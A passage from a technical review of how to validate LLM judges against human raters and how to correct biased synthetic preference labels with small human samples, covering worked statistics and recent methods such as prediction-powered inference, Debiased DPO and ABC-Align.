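Here d, Ana's win rate minus the judge's, is −0.05. The standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, s, is 0.59, and n is 100. If ε is 0.1, t is about −2.5, which is low enough for the judge to pass against Ana. If ε were 0, t would be about −0.8 and the judge would fail. The verdict can therefore depend on ε, the amount of quality the developer is willing to give up to save money, so a report of a pass should state it.

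When only two people remain and they choose different responses, the judge and Ana each match one of them, so the item is a tie whichever response the judge picks. Pairs that split the panel therefore have little influence on the result. This makes sense if the labels are meant to record preferences that people share, but less sense if the developer cares about minority tastes.

To compare judges with one another, Calderon and colleagues average each judge's win rates against all the people, such as the 0.85 against Ana in the example. The average is the probability that the judge's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen person's, measured against the labels of the rest of the panel.

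The researchers tried six LLMs with four ways of prompting on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one of the 24 combinations passed. That is a low bar with so many combinations, but it shows that LLMs can pass the test. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, did better than the open models.

### Testing a judge when everyone labels different items

Preference data rarely meets the test's main requirement, because each person usually labels only a few pairs and many public datasets don't record who labelled what. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed the requirement. Their version needs at least three human labels per item, but the labels can come from different people each time:

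1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, until it is as large as the original set.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of these labels and replace one of the three with the judge's label.
4. Measure agreement in the all-human set and in the mixed set, using Krippendorff's alpha.
5. Repeat the process several hundred times. The judge passes if the mixed set stays within an allowed loss of agreement in at least 95% of the repetitions.

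With three labels per item, the recommended allowance is:

allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among people)

Human agreement was 0.28 on MultiPref, one of the preference datasets in which raters often chose opposite responses, so the allowed loss is about 0.07. Replacing one label in three with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised the average agreement to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.24. Both averages are within the limit, but a judge can still fail if its results vary too much between repetitions.

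The researchers checked the procedure with simulated labels, where they knew the right answers and could make the judge more or less accurate than the people. With 200 items, a judge more accurate than the people passed 98% of the time, and a less accurate one passed less than 5% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate judge still passed 88% of the time. They also had one real dataset of small photographs with independent correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on this dataset, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

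Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. In 49 of those 71, the judge's labels made the panel more consistent than it was with people alone. The paper also reports a pass rate of 47%, but that figure uses the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge and dataset, so some of the increase may be luck.

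Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on how recent the model was. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompting method, but GPT-5.6 Terra passed on only 8 of 17, the same number as Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about persuasiveness, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels reduced agreement from 0.31 to 0.06. A strong new model that can replace people on one task may not be able to replace them on another.

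Judges that passed with 300 items typically needed about 110 to pass. A developer can therefore run a useful check with roughly 100 pairs and three labels for each. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per human label, 300 labels would cost at least $300.

The test has a serious limitation for preferences, because swapping in a poor judge makes little difference when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that guessed at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level, including comparisons of images (0.12), videos (0.04) and synthetic speech (0.01). A pass on such a dataset may reflect low human agreement more than the judge's quality.

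A judge can also pass the test by agreeing with the larger of two groups of raters. A developer who knows each rater's group can run the test within each group. Otherwise, they can use a stricter version that rejects a judge for making labels much more consistent, since that also hides differences between people. Neither version detects a bias that people and the judge share, because the human labels contain the same error.

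### When more than one answer is acceptable

People may also disagree because the rating form makes them choose one answer when they think two are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. The usual forced-choice format requires a single answer, while the response-set format lets raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

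Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 40 would accept either. If those 40 must choose and 90% of them say "no", the totals are 34 for "yes" and 66 for "no". Another comment might get the same totals from 34 people who are sure it is toxic and 66 who are sure it isn't. For the first comment, 70 people consider "yes" a reasonable answer, compared with 34 for the second. A moderator who wants to remove comments that most people think could reasonably be called toxic should remove only the first, but can't tell which one that is by looking at the forced choices.

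The paper expresses this as a product of matrices:

O = F × E × θ

θ is the distribution of response sets that people would give if they answered carefully. E describes slips, such as overlooking an acceptable answer, and F describes how people choose when several answers seem reasonable. O is the distribution of forced choices that the developer observes. In the example there are no slips, and under F, 10% of the undecided people choose "yes" and 90% choose "no".

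A judge may resolve unclear cases differently from the human raters. If raters tend to choose "no" when both answers are reasonable, a judge that outputs "yes" in those cases will often disagree with the majority label, even though it identifies the same cases as ambiguous. Another judge might match the raters' forced choices better because it also defaults to "no". Standard validation would rank the second judge higher, although it may be worse at finding the comments the moderator wants to remove.

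Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial LLMs and the Civil Comments dataset of toxicity ratings. The judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for indeterminacy. The size of the effect may not carry over, because they used only one dataset and it concerns toxicity rather than preferences. They also assume that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and resolve unclear cases in the same way, which is unlikely in a real panel.

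Preference data often contains invented preferences, because a rater who would be happy with either response has to choose one if the form doesn't allow a tie. The simplest remedy is to add a "both are acceptable" option and tell raters when to use it. Otherwise, methods that use a human sample to correct synthetic labels will treat the forced choices as the truth and shift the labels towards them.

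### What agreement with people leaves unproven

Social scientists distinguish between a reliable measurement, which gives similar results when repeated, and a valid one, which measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to LLM judges. They point out that most studies validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores. This evidence is only as good as the human scores. If raters answered without any real opinion, a judge's agreement with them doesn't show that it measures quality.

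Sometimes the judge and the human raters are given different tasks. For SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries, people compared five summaries at once and scored each one's fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether its sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues found that one later study had an LLM judge score each summary separately from 1 to 3 using a different definition of fluency, and another had the judge choose the more fluent of two summaries without defining the word. The judge's judgments might still correlate highly with the human ratings, but if they didn't, we couldn't tell whether the judge or the instructions were at fault.

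A judge's agreement with people on a fixed test set also doesn't rule out over-optimisation, because training can lead the policy to produce unusual responses that weren't in the test set. Developers who train on a judge's scores should therefore collect new human comparisons of the policy's responses during training.

An average can hide a bias where it does the most harm. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a list of facts, some true and some altered, and asked them to write sentences based only on those facts. Given a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, for example, one model wrote the real date, 1620. To measure how often this happened, the researchers used an LLM judge to score each text's faithfulness to the given facts from 1 to 5.

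They labelled 540 texts themselves and repeatedly adjusted the prompt of the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, to make its labels match theirs. They then tested the final prompt on 108 texts they had set aside. The table uses a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Judge | Kappa on the 540 | Kappa on the 108 | Exact matches on the 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.76 | 70% |
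| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.70 | 0.75 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 | 48% |

With 108 texts, the percentages have a standard error of about 4 points, so the top four judges are indistinguishable on exact matches. DeepSeek is clearly worse. Its fall from 0.56 to 0.35 suggests the researchers had fitted the prompt to its behaviour on the 540 texts, and they would not have noticed this without the second set.

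The choice of judge changed the study's conclusion. DeepSeek scored texts based on altered facts 0.18 points lower than those based on true facts, while Kimi K3 scored them only 0.05 points lower. DeepSeek had been within one point of the human score on 81% of the 540 texts, which might have seemed good enough. Kimi was also biased, scoring texts based on true facts 0.35 points higher than people did and those based on altered facts 0.16 points higher. That difference of 0.19 is almost four times the 0.05-point effect Kimi measured, so Kochelka and colleagues concluded that they couldn't separate the effect from the judge's bias.

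The same thing can happen when a developer compares two assistants. If the judge rates one of them slightly too high, its overall agreement with people may hardly change, but the other assistant might lose as a result. The developer should measure the judge's agreement with people for each assistant separately, as well as for all responses together.

### Checks in which a model supplies some of the answers

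A human check is less valuable when a model helps carry it out. In *Specalign*, Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's behaviour rules into preference pairs, then checked whether each preferred response followed the rules and each rejected one broke them. The three raters were two computer science PhD students and GPT-5.2. Two raters agreed 95.6% of the time on average, and all three agreed 93.7% of the time.

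The paper describes GPT-5.2 as an independent judge that took no part in generating the data. But the cost breakdown lists GPT-5.2 as the model that decided whether responses broke the rules and scored their quality. If that list is right, GPT-5.2, one of the three raters, was checking labels it had helped to make and would tend to repeat its own mistakes.

This probably didn't change the result much, since the two students must have agreed at least 93.7% of the time. A bigger problem is that these figures measure only how often the raters agreed with one another, and three raters could agree perfectly that a label was wrong. To show that the synthetic labels are right, a developer should report the share of them that people judged correct before seeing any model's opinion.

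Seeing a model's judgment can change a person's own. In a separate check of the judge that scored rule compliance, the students saw its scores and agreed with them 96.9% of the time. In the MT-Bench study, people whose choice differed from GPT-4's were shown its judgment afterwards. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. A person who accepts a model's verdict after reading it might have chosen differently alone, so this kind of check will usually overstate agreement.

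Models can also end up supplying the reference labels. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a set of 54 code directories in which senior engineers scored only 15, and a model adjusted to match their scores labelled the other 39. Suppose a new judge agrees with that model on 90% of such items but with engineers on only 70%. Its measured agreement on the full set would be:

(39 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.7) / 54 = 84%

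The 84% comes mostly from agreement with another model, although it looks like agreement with experts. Reporting the two groups separately would show the difference, but 15 items are too few for a precise estimate.

### Using experts to check a judge

Ordinary raters may not know which response is better in specialised work, so experts need to check the judge. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir et al., 2026) recruited 47 professionals to write 413 business questions based on cases from their own work. Six models answered each question. Two experts then independently ranked the answers, scored them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules, and marked them against a checklist written by the question's author.

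The experts often disagreed. Their rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.34. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties, 0.34 means that two experts ordered a pair of answers the same way about 67% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the researchers used as an LLM judge, had a correlation of 0.47 with individual experts, or about 74% agreement. It put the six models in the same order as the experts did, but its scores were further apart than theirs.

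| Model | Experts' average score | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 |

The judge overrated the three strongest models and underrated the three weakest. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.10 points for experts and 1.82 for the judge. Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's high correlation is an artefact of these exaggerated differences. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's measure depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scale doesn't change. A simpler explanation is that the judge, like GPT-4 in the MT-Bench study, was closer to the group's view than individual raters were.

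The exaggeration matters when a developer needs to know how good a model is, not just which model is better. The researchers counted an answer as solving the question only if its average score was at least 3. Mistral Large's overall average was just above 3 when the experts scored it and clearly below 3 when the judge did. The study tested only one judge, so others may not exaggerate in the same way.

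OpenAI also used experts to check automated graders in two projects from 2025. In HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for answers to health questions, and OpenAI compared a model's decisions about whether answers met some of those criteria with physicians' decisions. In GDPval, experienced professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced them. The automated grader agreed with the experts slightly less often than the experts agreed with one another.

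Expert checks are expensive because long answers take hours to assess. The answers in *EuroExec* averaged about 7,500 words, and an expert needed around five hours to assess all six answers to a question. At that rate, having three experts assess each of 100 pairs of answers would take about 500 hours of expert time.

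## Correcting synthetic preferences with a small human sample

A developer can still use an AI judge's labels if they differ from people's on one pair in five. The pairs that people also labelled show the size and direction of the judge's bias, which the developer can then subtract from the judge's results on the pairs nobody checked. This method, called debiasing, can correct an estimate of how often people prefer one model to another. With more assumptions, it can also correct the training of a policy on synthetic preferences.

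### Why more synthetic labels don't remove a bias

Suppose a judge compares answers from models A and B to 10,000 prompts and favours A on 62% of them. A different random set of 10,000 prompts would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error from this random variation is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000) = 0.005

That is half a percentage point. Now suppose people would prefer A on only 55% of the prompts, and the judge's figure is higher because it likes A's longer answers. The expected squared error of the judge's figure has two parts:

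expected squared error = bias² + variance / N

Increasing N, the number of synthetic labels, reduces only the error from random variation. With a million labels, the standard error would fall to 0.05 points, but the bias would still be 7 points. The developer can't measure this bias from the judge's outputs alone, so some human labels are needed.

### The prediction-powered estimate

The standard correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science* in 2023. People label a small random sample of pairs, and the judge labels the same sample as well as the large set. The corrected rate is:

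corrected rate = judge's rate on many pairs − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

If both sets come from the same source, the judge's expected rate is the same on each, so the two judge terms cancel on average and leave the rate at which people prefer A. This holds however bad the judge is, though a worse judge makes the result noisier.

Suppose people label 400 pairs and prefer A on 54% of them, while the judge favours A on 61%. The judge's lean is 7 points, so the corrected rate is 62 − 7 = 55%. The judge and the people disagree on 80 of the 400 pairs, or 20%:

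| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| People pick A | 190 | 26 |
| People pick B | 54 | 130 |

The judge's lean comes from the imbalance between the 54 disagreements in one direction and the 26 in the other. If the 80 disagreements had split evenly, the judge would have made just as many mistakes, but its win rate would have needed no correction.

To get the standard error, score each pair as the judge's choice minus the people's, with A as 1 and B as 0. The score is 1 on 54 pairs, −1 on 26 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.07², or 0.195. The standard error of the corrected rate is:

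√(0.195 / 400 + 0.236 / 10,000) = 0.023

The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.54 × 0.46 / 400), or 0.025. The correction reduces this from 2.5 percentage points to 2.3. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the developer gets roughly the precision of 485 human labels, about 1.2 times as many as were collected.

About 95% of the remaining variance comes from the 400 pairs, so running the judge on more prompts would help little. The 95% interval around the corrected rate runs from about 50.6% to 59.4%, which narrowly supports the conclusion that people prefer A. The judge's uncorrected interval, 61% to 63%, lies above it.

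### Giving the judge less weight

The correction above takes the judge's labels at full weight, which imports a lot of noise if the judge often disagrees with people. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give a more general form that can be written for a win rate as:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on many pairs − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 0 the developer ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 this is the correction already described. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, so the developer can choose the one with the least variance:

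λ = C / [V × (1 + n/N)]

C is the covariance between the judge's labels and people's, V is the variance of the judge's labels, and n is the number of human labels. In the example, C is 190/400 − 0.61 × 0.54 = 0.146 and V is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238, so λ is 0.59. The estimate becomes 54.6% with a standard error of 2.0 points. It is now as precise as an estimate from about 1.5 times as many human labels alone, up from 1.2 times.

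Giving the judge full weight can even make the estimate less precise. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 disagreed with people on about 30% of comparisons between models of similar strength. At that rate, the example's standard error would be 2.8 points, which is higher than it would be if the developer ignored the judge. Choosing λ well avoids this, but the developer has to estimate λ from the same small sample. Frankel and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Mani and colleagues that the weighted method can still do worse than human labels alone if the judge's correlation with people is too low for the sample size.

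### How many human labels a correction needs

The number of human labels saved depends mainly on how strongly the judge's labels correlate with people's. If that correlation is ρ and synthetic labels are unlimited, the best weighting makes each human label give as much precision as 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. The table applies this formula to two models that people prefer equally often, with a judge that is equally likely to err in either direction.

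| Judge's agreement with people | Worth of a human label, full weight | Worth of a human label, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 85% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Agreement here means agreement with whoever supplied each label, usually a single rater. So if each rater picks the majority view 85% of the time, even a perfect judge reduces the number of human labels needed by only about half.

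With the judge in the worked example, estimating a win rate to within 3 points at 95% confidence would take about 680 human labels, compared with 1,060 without the judge. Estimating it to within 2 points would take about 1,530 instead of 2,390. These counts are for one overall win rate. If a developer splits 400 labels evenly across eight topics, the estimate of the judge's lean on each topic has a standard error of about 6 points, so a 7-point lean on medical questions would be hard to tell from chance.

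A developer may also be able to buy human judgments at different prices. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider a moderator who receives two models' risk scores for the same post. The moderator can quickly judge which score is closer to the truth, at a cost of 1, or investigate fully at a higher cost. If an investigation costs 5, a budget of 1,000 buys 200 investigations, or 100 investigations and 500 quick comparisons.

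Dong and colleagues first use a small labelled set to estimate which posts would be most informative to check, then divide the budget to minimise the variance of the final estimate. Quick comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. Some full investigations are always necessary, because the estimate doesn't settle on the right answer from comparisons alone, however many the moderator makes. A comparison shows which of two scores is closer to the truth, but not how far off either is.

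### The factor-of-two limit

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a general limit on these savings. As Frankel and colleagues summarise it, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many synthetic labels are added.

A simple case shows where the two comes from. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gets 80% right. The judge answers the same questions, also gets 80% right, and marks the model correct whenever their answers match. The judge's mark is therefore wrong exactly when its own answer is wrong. How much this helps depends on how often the two fail together:

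- If they fail on the same questions, the judge marks every answer correct and its labels are worthless.
- If their failures are independent, the judge's labels make each human label worth about 1.4.
- If they never fail on the same question, each human label is worth 1.6.

The best-case saving factor is twice the model's accuracy, so it is 1.6 at 80% accuracy, 1.9 at 95%, and never more than 2. Models trained on similar data probably share many mistakes, which would put the real saving well below this limit.

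The limit matters most for the strongest models, because nobody has a better model to judge them. It doesn't bind a developer who tests a small model with a much stronger judge. The limit also concerns accuracy against correct answers, and preference comparisons have no equivalent to the accuracy of the model being judged. For preferences, the saving still depends on the correlation. In the table above, a judge must agree with individual raters more than about 85% of the time to save over half of the labels. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that accept a small bias in exchange for less variance.

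### Correcting from the judge's error rates

Another approach describes the judge by two error rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often it picks A when people pick A, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often it picks A when people pick B. If people prefer A at rate θ, the judge should favour A at this rate:

judge's rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ

In the worked example, the TPR is 190/216 = 88% and the FPR is 54/184 = 29%. Solving for θ with the judge's rate of 62% gives about 56%, close to the prediction-powered estimate.

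If a developer uses known bounds on these rates in place of human labels, the equation gives only a range for θ. For example, if the TPR is between 85% and 90% and the FPR is between 26% and 33%, θ could be anywhere from 51% to 61%. The developer also needs a source for the bounds.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the bounds from the small human-labelled sample. For each error rate, they take the central range that has a 75% probability of containing it, given the sample. For the 400 pairs above, this gives roughly the bounds just used. They then search for the values of θ, TPR and FPR that make all the observed labels most probable while keeping both error rates within their ranges. The ranges narrow as the human sample grows.

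Their analysis shows how valuable it would be to know the judge's error rates exactly. The human labels would then be worth this many times their number:

1 + (N/n) × ρ²

If the judge's error rates are known, adding 10,000 synthetic labels to 400 human labels, with ρ² of 0.36, makes the estimate about as precise as 10 times as many human labels would. If the error rates are unknown, that factor is only 1.5, because most of the information in the human labels is used to measure the judge. Assuming the wrong error rates, however, biases the estimate. In this example, setting the false positive rate 3 points too high would make the estimate about 2 points too low, and adding more labels of both kinds in the same proportion wouldn't remove that error.

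In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by at most about 9% compared with prediction-powered methods, which is like having 10% more human labels. Grouping items by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. The experiments used yes-or-no labels on single items, not preferences. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory covers fixed error rates, whereas in practice they estimate the ranges from labels they reuse in the final calculation.

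### Debiased DPO

Training on synthetic preferences raises the same problem as estimating a win rate, because the policy learns the judge's bias along with everything else. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the prediction-powered correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to the starting model. For responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x, it calculates a margin:

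m = β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]

This takes the place of the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss ℓ is −log sigmoid(m) if the label favours y₁ and −log sigmoid(−m) if it favours y₂. Debiased DPO, published in February 2026, averages this loss over N pairs labelled by the judge and subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias from n pairs that people also labelled:

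loss = average of ℓ(judge's label) − average of w × [ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(person's label)]

The bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree. When they disagree, it replaces the effect of the judge's choice with the effect of the person's. If the judge chose y₂ and the person chose y₁, the bracket equals m, so the loss keeps falling at a steady rate as the policy moves towards the person's choice.

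Ordinary DPO loss flattens out once the policy strongly favours the preferred response, but the corrected loss doesn't flatten on pairs where the labels disagree, so a large model could lower it indefinitely by memorising those few pairs. The proof avoids this by assuming that rewards are bounded, but in practice a developer would have to rely on short training or some other restraint.

#### Reweighting responses from another model

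The weight w is needed because human-labelled pairs often come from an older dataset, with responses written by a different model. It makes pairs count more if the model that wrote the synthetic pairs would have been likely to write them too:

w = [p(y₁|x) / q(y₁|x)] × [p(y₂|x) / q(y₂|x)]

Here p is a response's probability under the model that generated the judge-labelled pairs, and q is its probability under the model that generated the human-labelled ones. If p is twice q for both responses, the pair has a weight of 4. If the two models are the same, every weight is 1.

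For long responses the weights can become extreme, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If a pair has two responses of 500 word pieces each, and p exceeds q by 1% on every piece, the pair's weight is about 21,000, and it could dominate the correction. The weights also adjust only for who wrote the responses. They don't help if the old dataset had different prompts or raters with different tastes.

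#### The guarantee

Xia and colleagues bound the average reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Up to a constant factor, the loss in reward is at most:

(1 / βε) × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)]

In this formula, v measures how complex the set of possible policies is, ν is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, and ε is a lower limit on the starting model's probabilities and on the weights. More synthetic labels shrink only the term with N. The term with n shrinks with more human labels or a better judge, so a better judge reduces the number of human labels needed.

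The formula is useful for seeing which factors matter, but not for calculating a sample size. A response of 100 pieces, each with probability one half, has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so 1/ε would be enormous. The theorem also assumes that the policies considered include one that fits people's rewards exactly.

#### Experiments with Debiased DPO

The researchers took three datasets, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad judge, and restored the original labels on a random 20% of pairs. The table compares ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, Debiased DPO, and DPO on entirely correct labels. For the last row, they used a small language model's actual labels instead of random flips. They compared film reviews with the starting model's reviews, and the other responses with reference answers.

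| Win rate | Mixed labels | Debiased DPO | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 90% of the gap on summaries and dialogue when the errors were random, but only 60% when they came from a real model. The real-model result is more relevant to a developer because a real model's errors can consistently favor one kind of response. A judge that errs at random 40% of the time still picks the better response in most pairs of every kind, but one that is biased toward long answers may be wrong on nearly all pairs where the shorter answer is better.

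The experiments don't show how much the synthetic labels contributed, because they didn't include a comparison with DPO on the 20% of correct labels alone. They don't test the reweighting either, since the human-labelled pairs were a random sample of the same responses. Some of the "human" labels also came from language models. GPT-4o-mini supplied them for film reviews, and in the last row Qwen3-30B both supplied them and judged the results.

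Xia and colleagues also propose a version that estimates preference probabilities directly, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that, with enough data and accurate estimates of the judge and the response probabilities, no standard estimator of the policy's win rate has lower variance than theirs. But on summaries, this version raised the win rate only from 66.2% to 71.7%, compared with 73.1% for a simpler method with no correction and 85.3% for correct labels. Giving extra weight to the human labels raised the corrected version's win rate to 77.6%.

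### DeDPO for image models

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use almost the same loss to train models that generate images from text. They show that the correction amounts to changing the target label. On a pair that only the judge has labelled, the target is the judge's label. On a pair that a person has also labelled, it is:

target = judge's label + (total pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (person's label − judge's label)

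If people label a quarter of the pairs, the target is 4 when the judge's label is 0 and the person's is 1, and −3 when the labels are the other way around. These values lie far outside the usual range of 0 to 1 because each human correction also stands in for mistakes on three pairs that nobody checked.

The researchers trained two image models, SD1.5 and SDXL, on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. People had labelled 1,250 of the pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, labelled the rest. The table gives PickScore, the output of a reward model trained on people's choices between images.

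| Training labels | SD1.5, FiFA | SDXL, FiFA | SD1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| The same, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On the FiFA data, the corrected mixture did about as well as using four times as many human labels. On HPDv2, the four methods are so close that the results are weak evidence about the correction.

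Another test, which kept about 1,200 human labels and increased the synthetic ones from 3,000 to 98,000, supports the point about synthetic labels and bias. Ordinary DPO's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 synthetic labels, then fell to 21.69. The corrected version's score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. The correction prevented the decline, but the extra labels still brought little improvement.

Better labels may not fully explain the improvement. CLIP, an older model also tested as a judge, agreed with people only about half the time, so its labels should add almost nothing. Yet the corrected SD1.5 model scored 21.90 with them, compared with 21.76 for human labels alone. The larger push on corrected pairs may itself have changed the training, or the difference may be chance. SDXL scored 22.57 with or without CLIP's labels.

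No people judged the images from the finished models. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the corrected SDXL model to the one trained entirely on human labels by about 57% to 30%, with the rest ties. The same result from human judges would be remarkable, but Gemini may have favored the corrected model because it was trained largely on another AI's preferences.

Pham and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is right on average whatever the judge's quality, and that an imperfect judge slows learning only slightly. The second result requires the judge to have learned from separate data. If the judge has trained on the human-labelled pairs, it will reproduce their labels and appear unbiased, so the correction will shrink towards zero while the judge's mistakes on other pairs remain. A developer should keep the correcting sample out of the judge's training data and prompt.

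### ABC-Align and accepting some bias

An unbiased correction can be a poor choice when human labels are very scarce. Its variance has a minimum that depends on the number of human labels, and Frankel and colleagues prove that synthetic labels can't lower that minimum except in a special case. In the worked example, the minimum corresponds to a standard error of 2.0 points. ABC-Align, from September 2026, achieves a lower variance by leaving part of the judge's bias uncorrected.

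At each training step the method calculates three gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's parameters, and mixes them:

update = a × (people's labels, small set) + b × (judge's labels, large set) + (1 − a − b) × (judge's labels, small set)

The remaining bias is (1 − a) times the judge's bias. Earlier methods fix a at 1, so that none remains. ABC-Align adjusts both a and b during training. With plenty of synthetic labels, the best value of a is:

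a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the judge's bias, and S is the variance in people's labels that the judge's labels don't explain. The same formula works for a win rate. In the example, B is 0.07 and S is about 0.16, so with 400 human labels a is 0.92 and it is best to correct nearly all the bias. With 50 human labels, a would be 0.61. If B were 0.02, a would be 0.50 even with 400 labels.

Nobody knows B in advance. With 50 labels, the estimate of a 7-point bias would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a developer could easily leave too much of the bias in place. The proofs that ABC-Align beats unbiased methods apply to the best fixed values of a and b, with an allowance for having to learn them that shrinks as training continues.

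#### Experiments with ABC-Align

The main experiments trained the final layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on about 80,000 pairs from Skywork. In most of these experiments, the synthetic labels were the original labels with a random 5% to 20% flipped. When 1% of pairs kept their original labels and the judge was wrong on 20% of the others, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy on unseen pairs. The best unbiased method reached 70%, and training on the 1% alone reached 64%.

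The researchers also used real reward models as judges, with original labels on 5% of pairs. These judges had systematic biases, such as a preference for certain formatting.

| Judge and its agreement with the original labels | Original labels only | Uncorrected mixture | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
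| GPT-2-large, 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer, 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The first two columns of results are as expected, with the uncorrected mixture getting worse as the judge does. The ABC-Align column is harder to explain. ABC-Align did better with the 74% judge than with the 82% judge, and it gained 5 points from an untrained judge that agreed with the original labels no more often than chance. As with CLIP, some of the gain probably comes from changes to the training process, not from information in the synthetic labels. In another test, with 5% original labels and 10% flips, ABC-Align scored only about 68%, which is hard to reconcile with the 77% it reached in the main results with fewer original labels and more flips.

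ABC-Align also performed best when the researchers trained a whole 3-billion-parameter policy with DPO. With original labels on 5% of pairs, its accuracy was 72%, against 69% for the unbiased correction and 64% for the original labels alone. But the pairs came from UltraFeedback, where a model supplied the original labels. In a third experiment, on school maths problems, automatic checks replaced human labels. These experiments show that a small trusted set can improve training on a large untrusted one, but they are weaker evidence about human preferences, which much of the trusted data didn't record.

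### When the human labels are biased

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Xia and colleagues used Qwen3-30B in place of the human in one experiment and as the unreliable AI judge in another. The correction worked in both because it moves a policy towards whichever source the developer has decided to trust.

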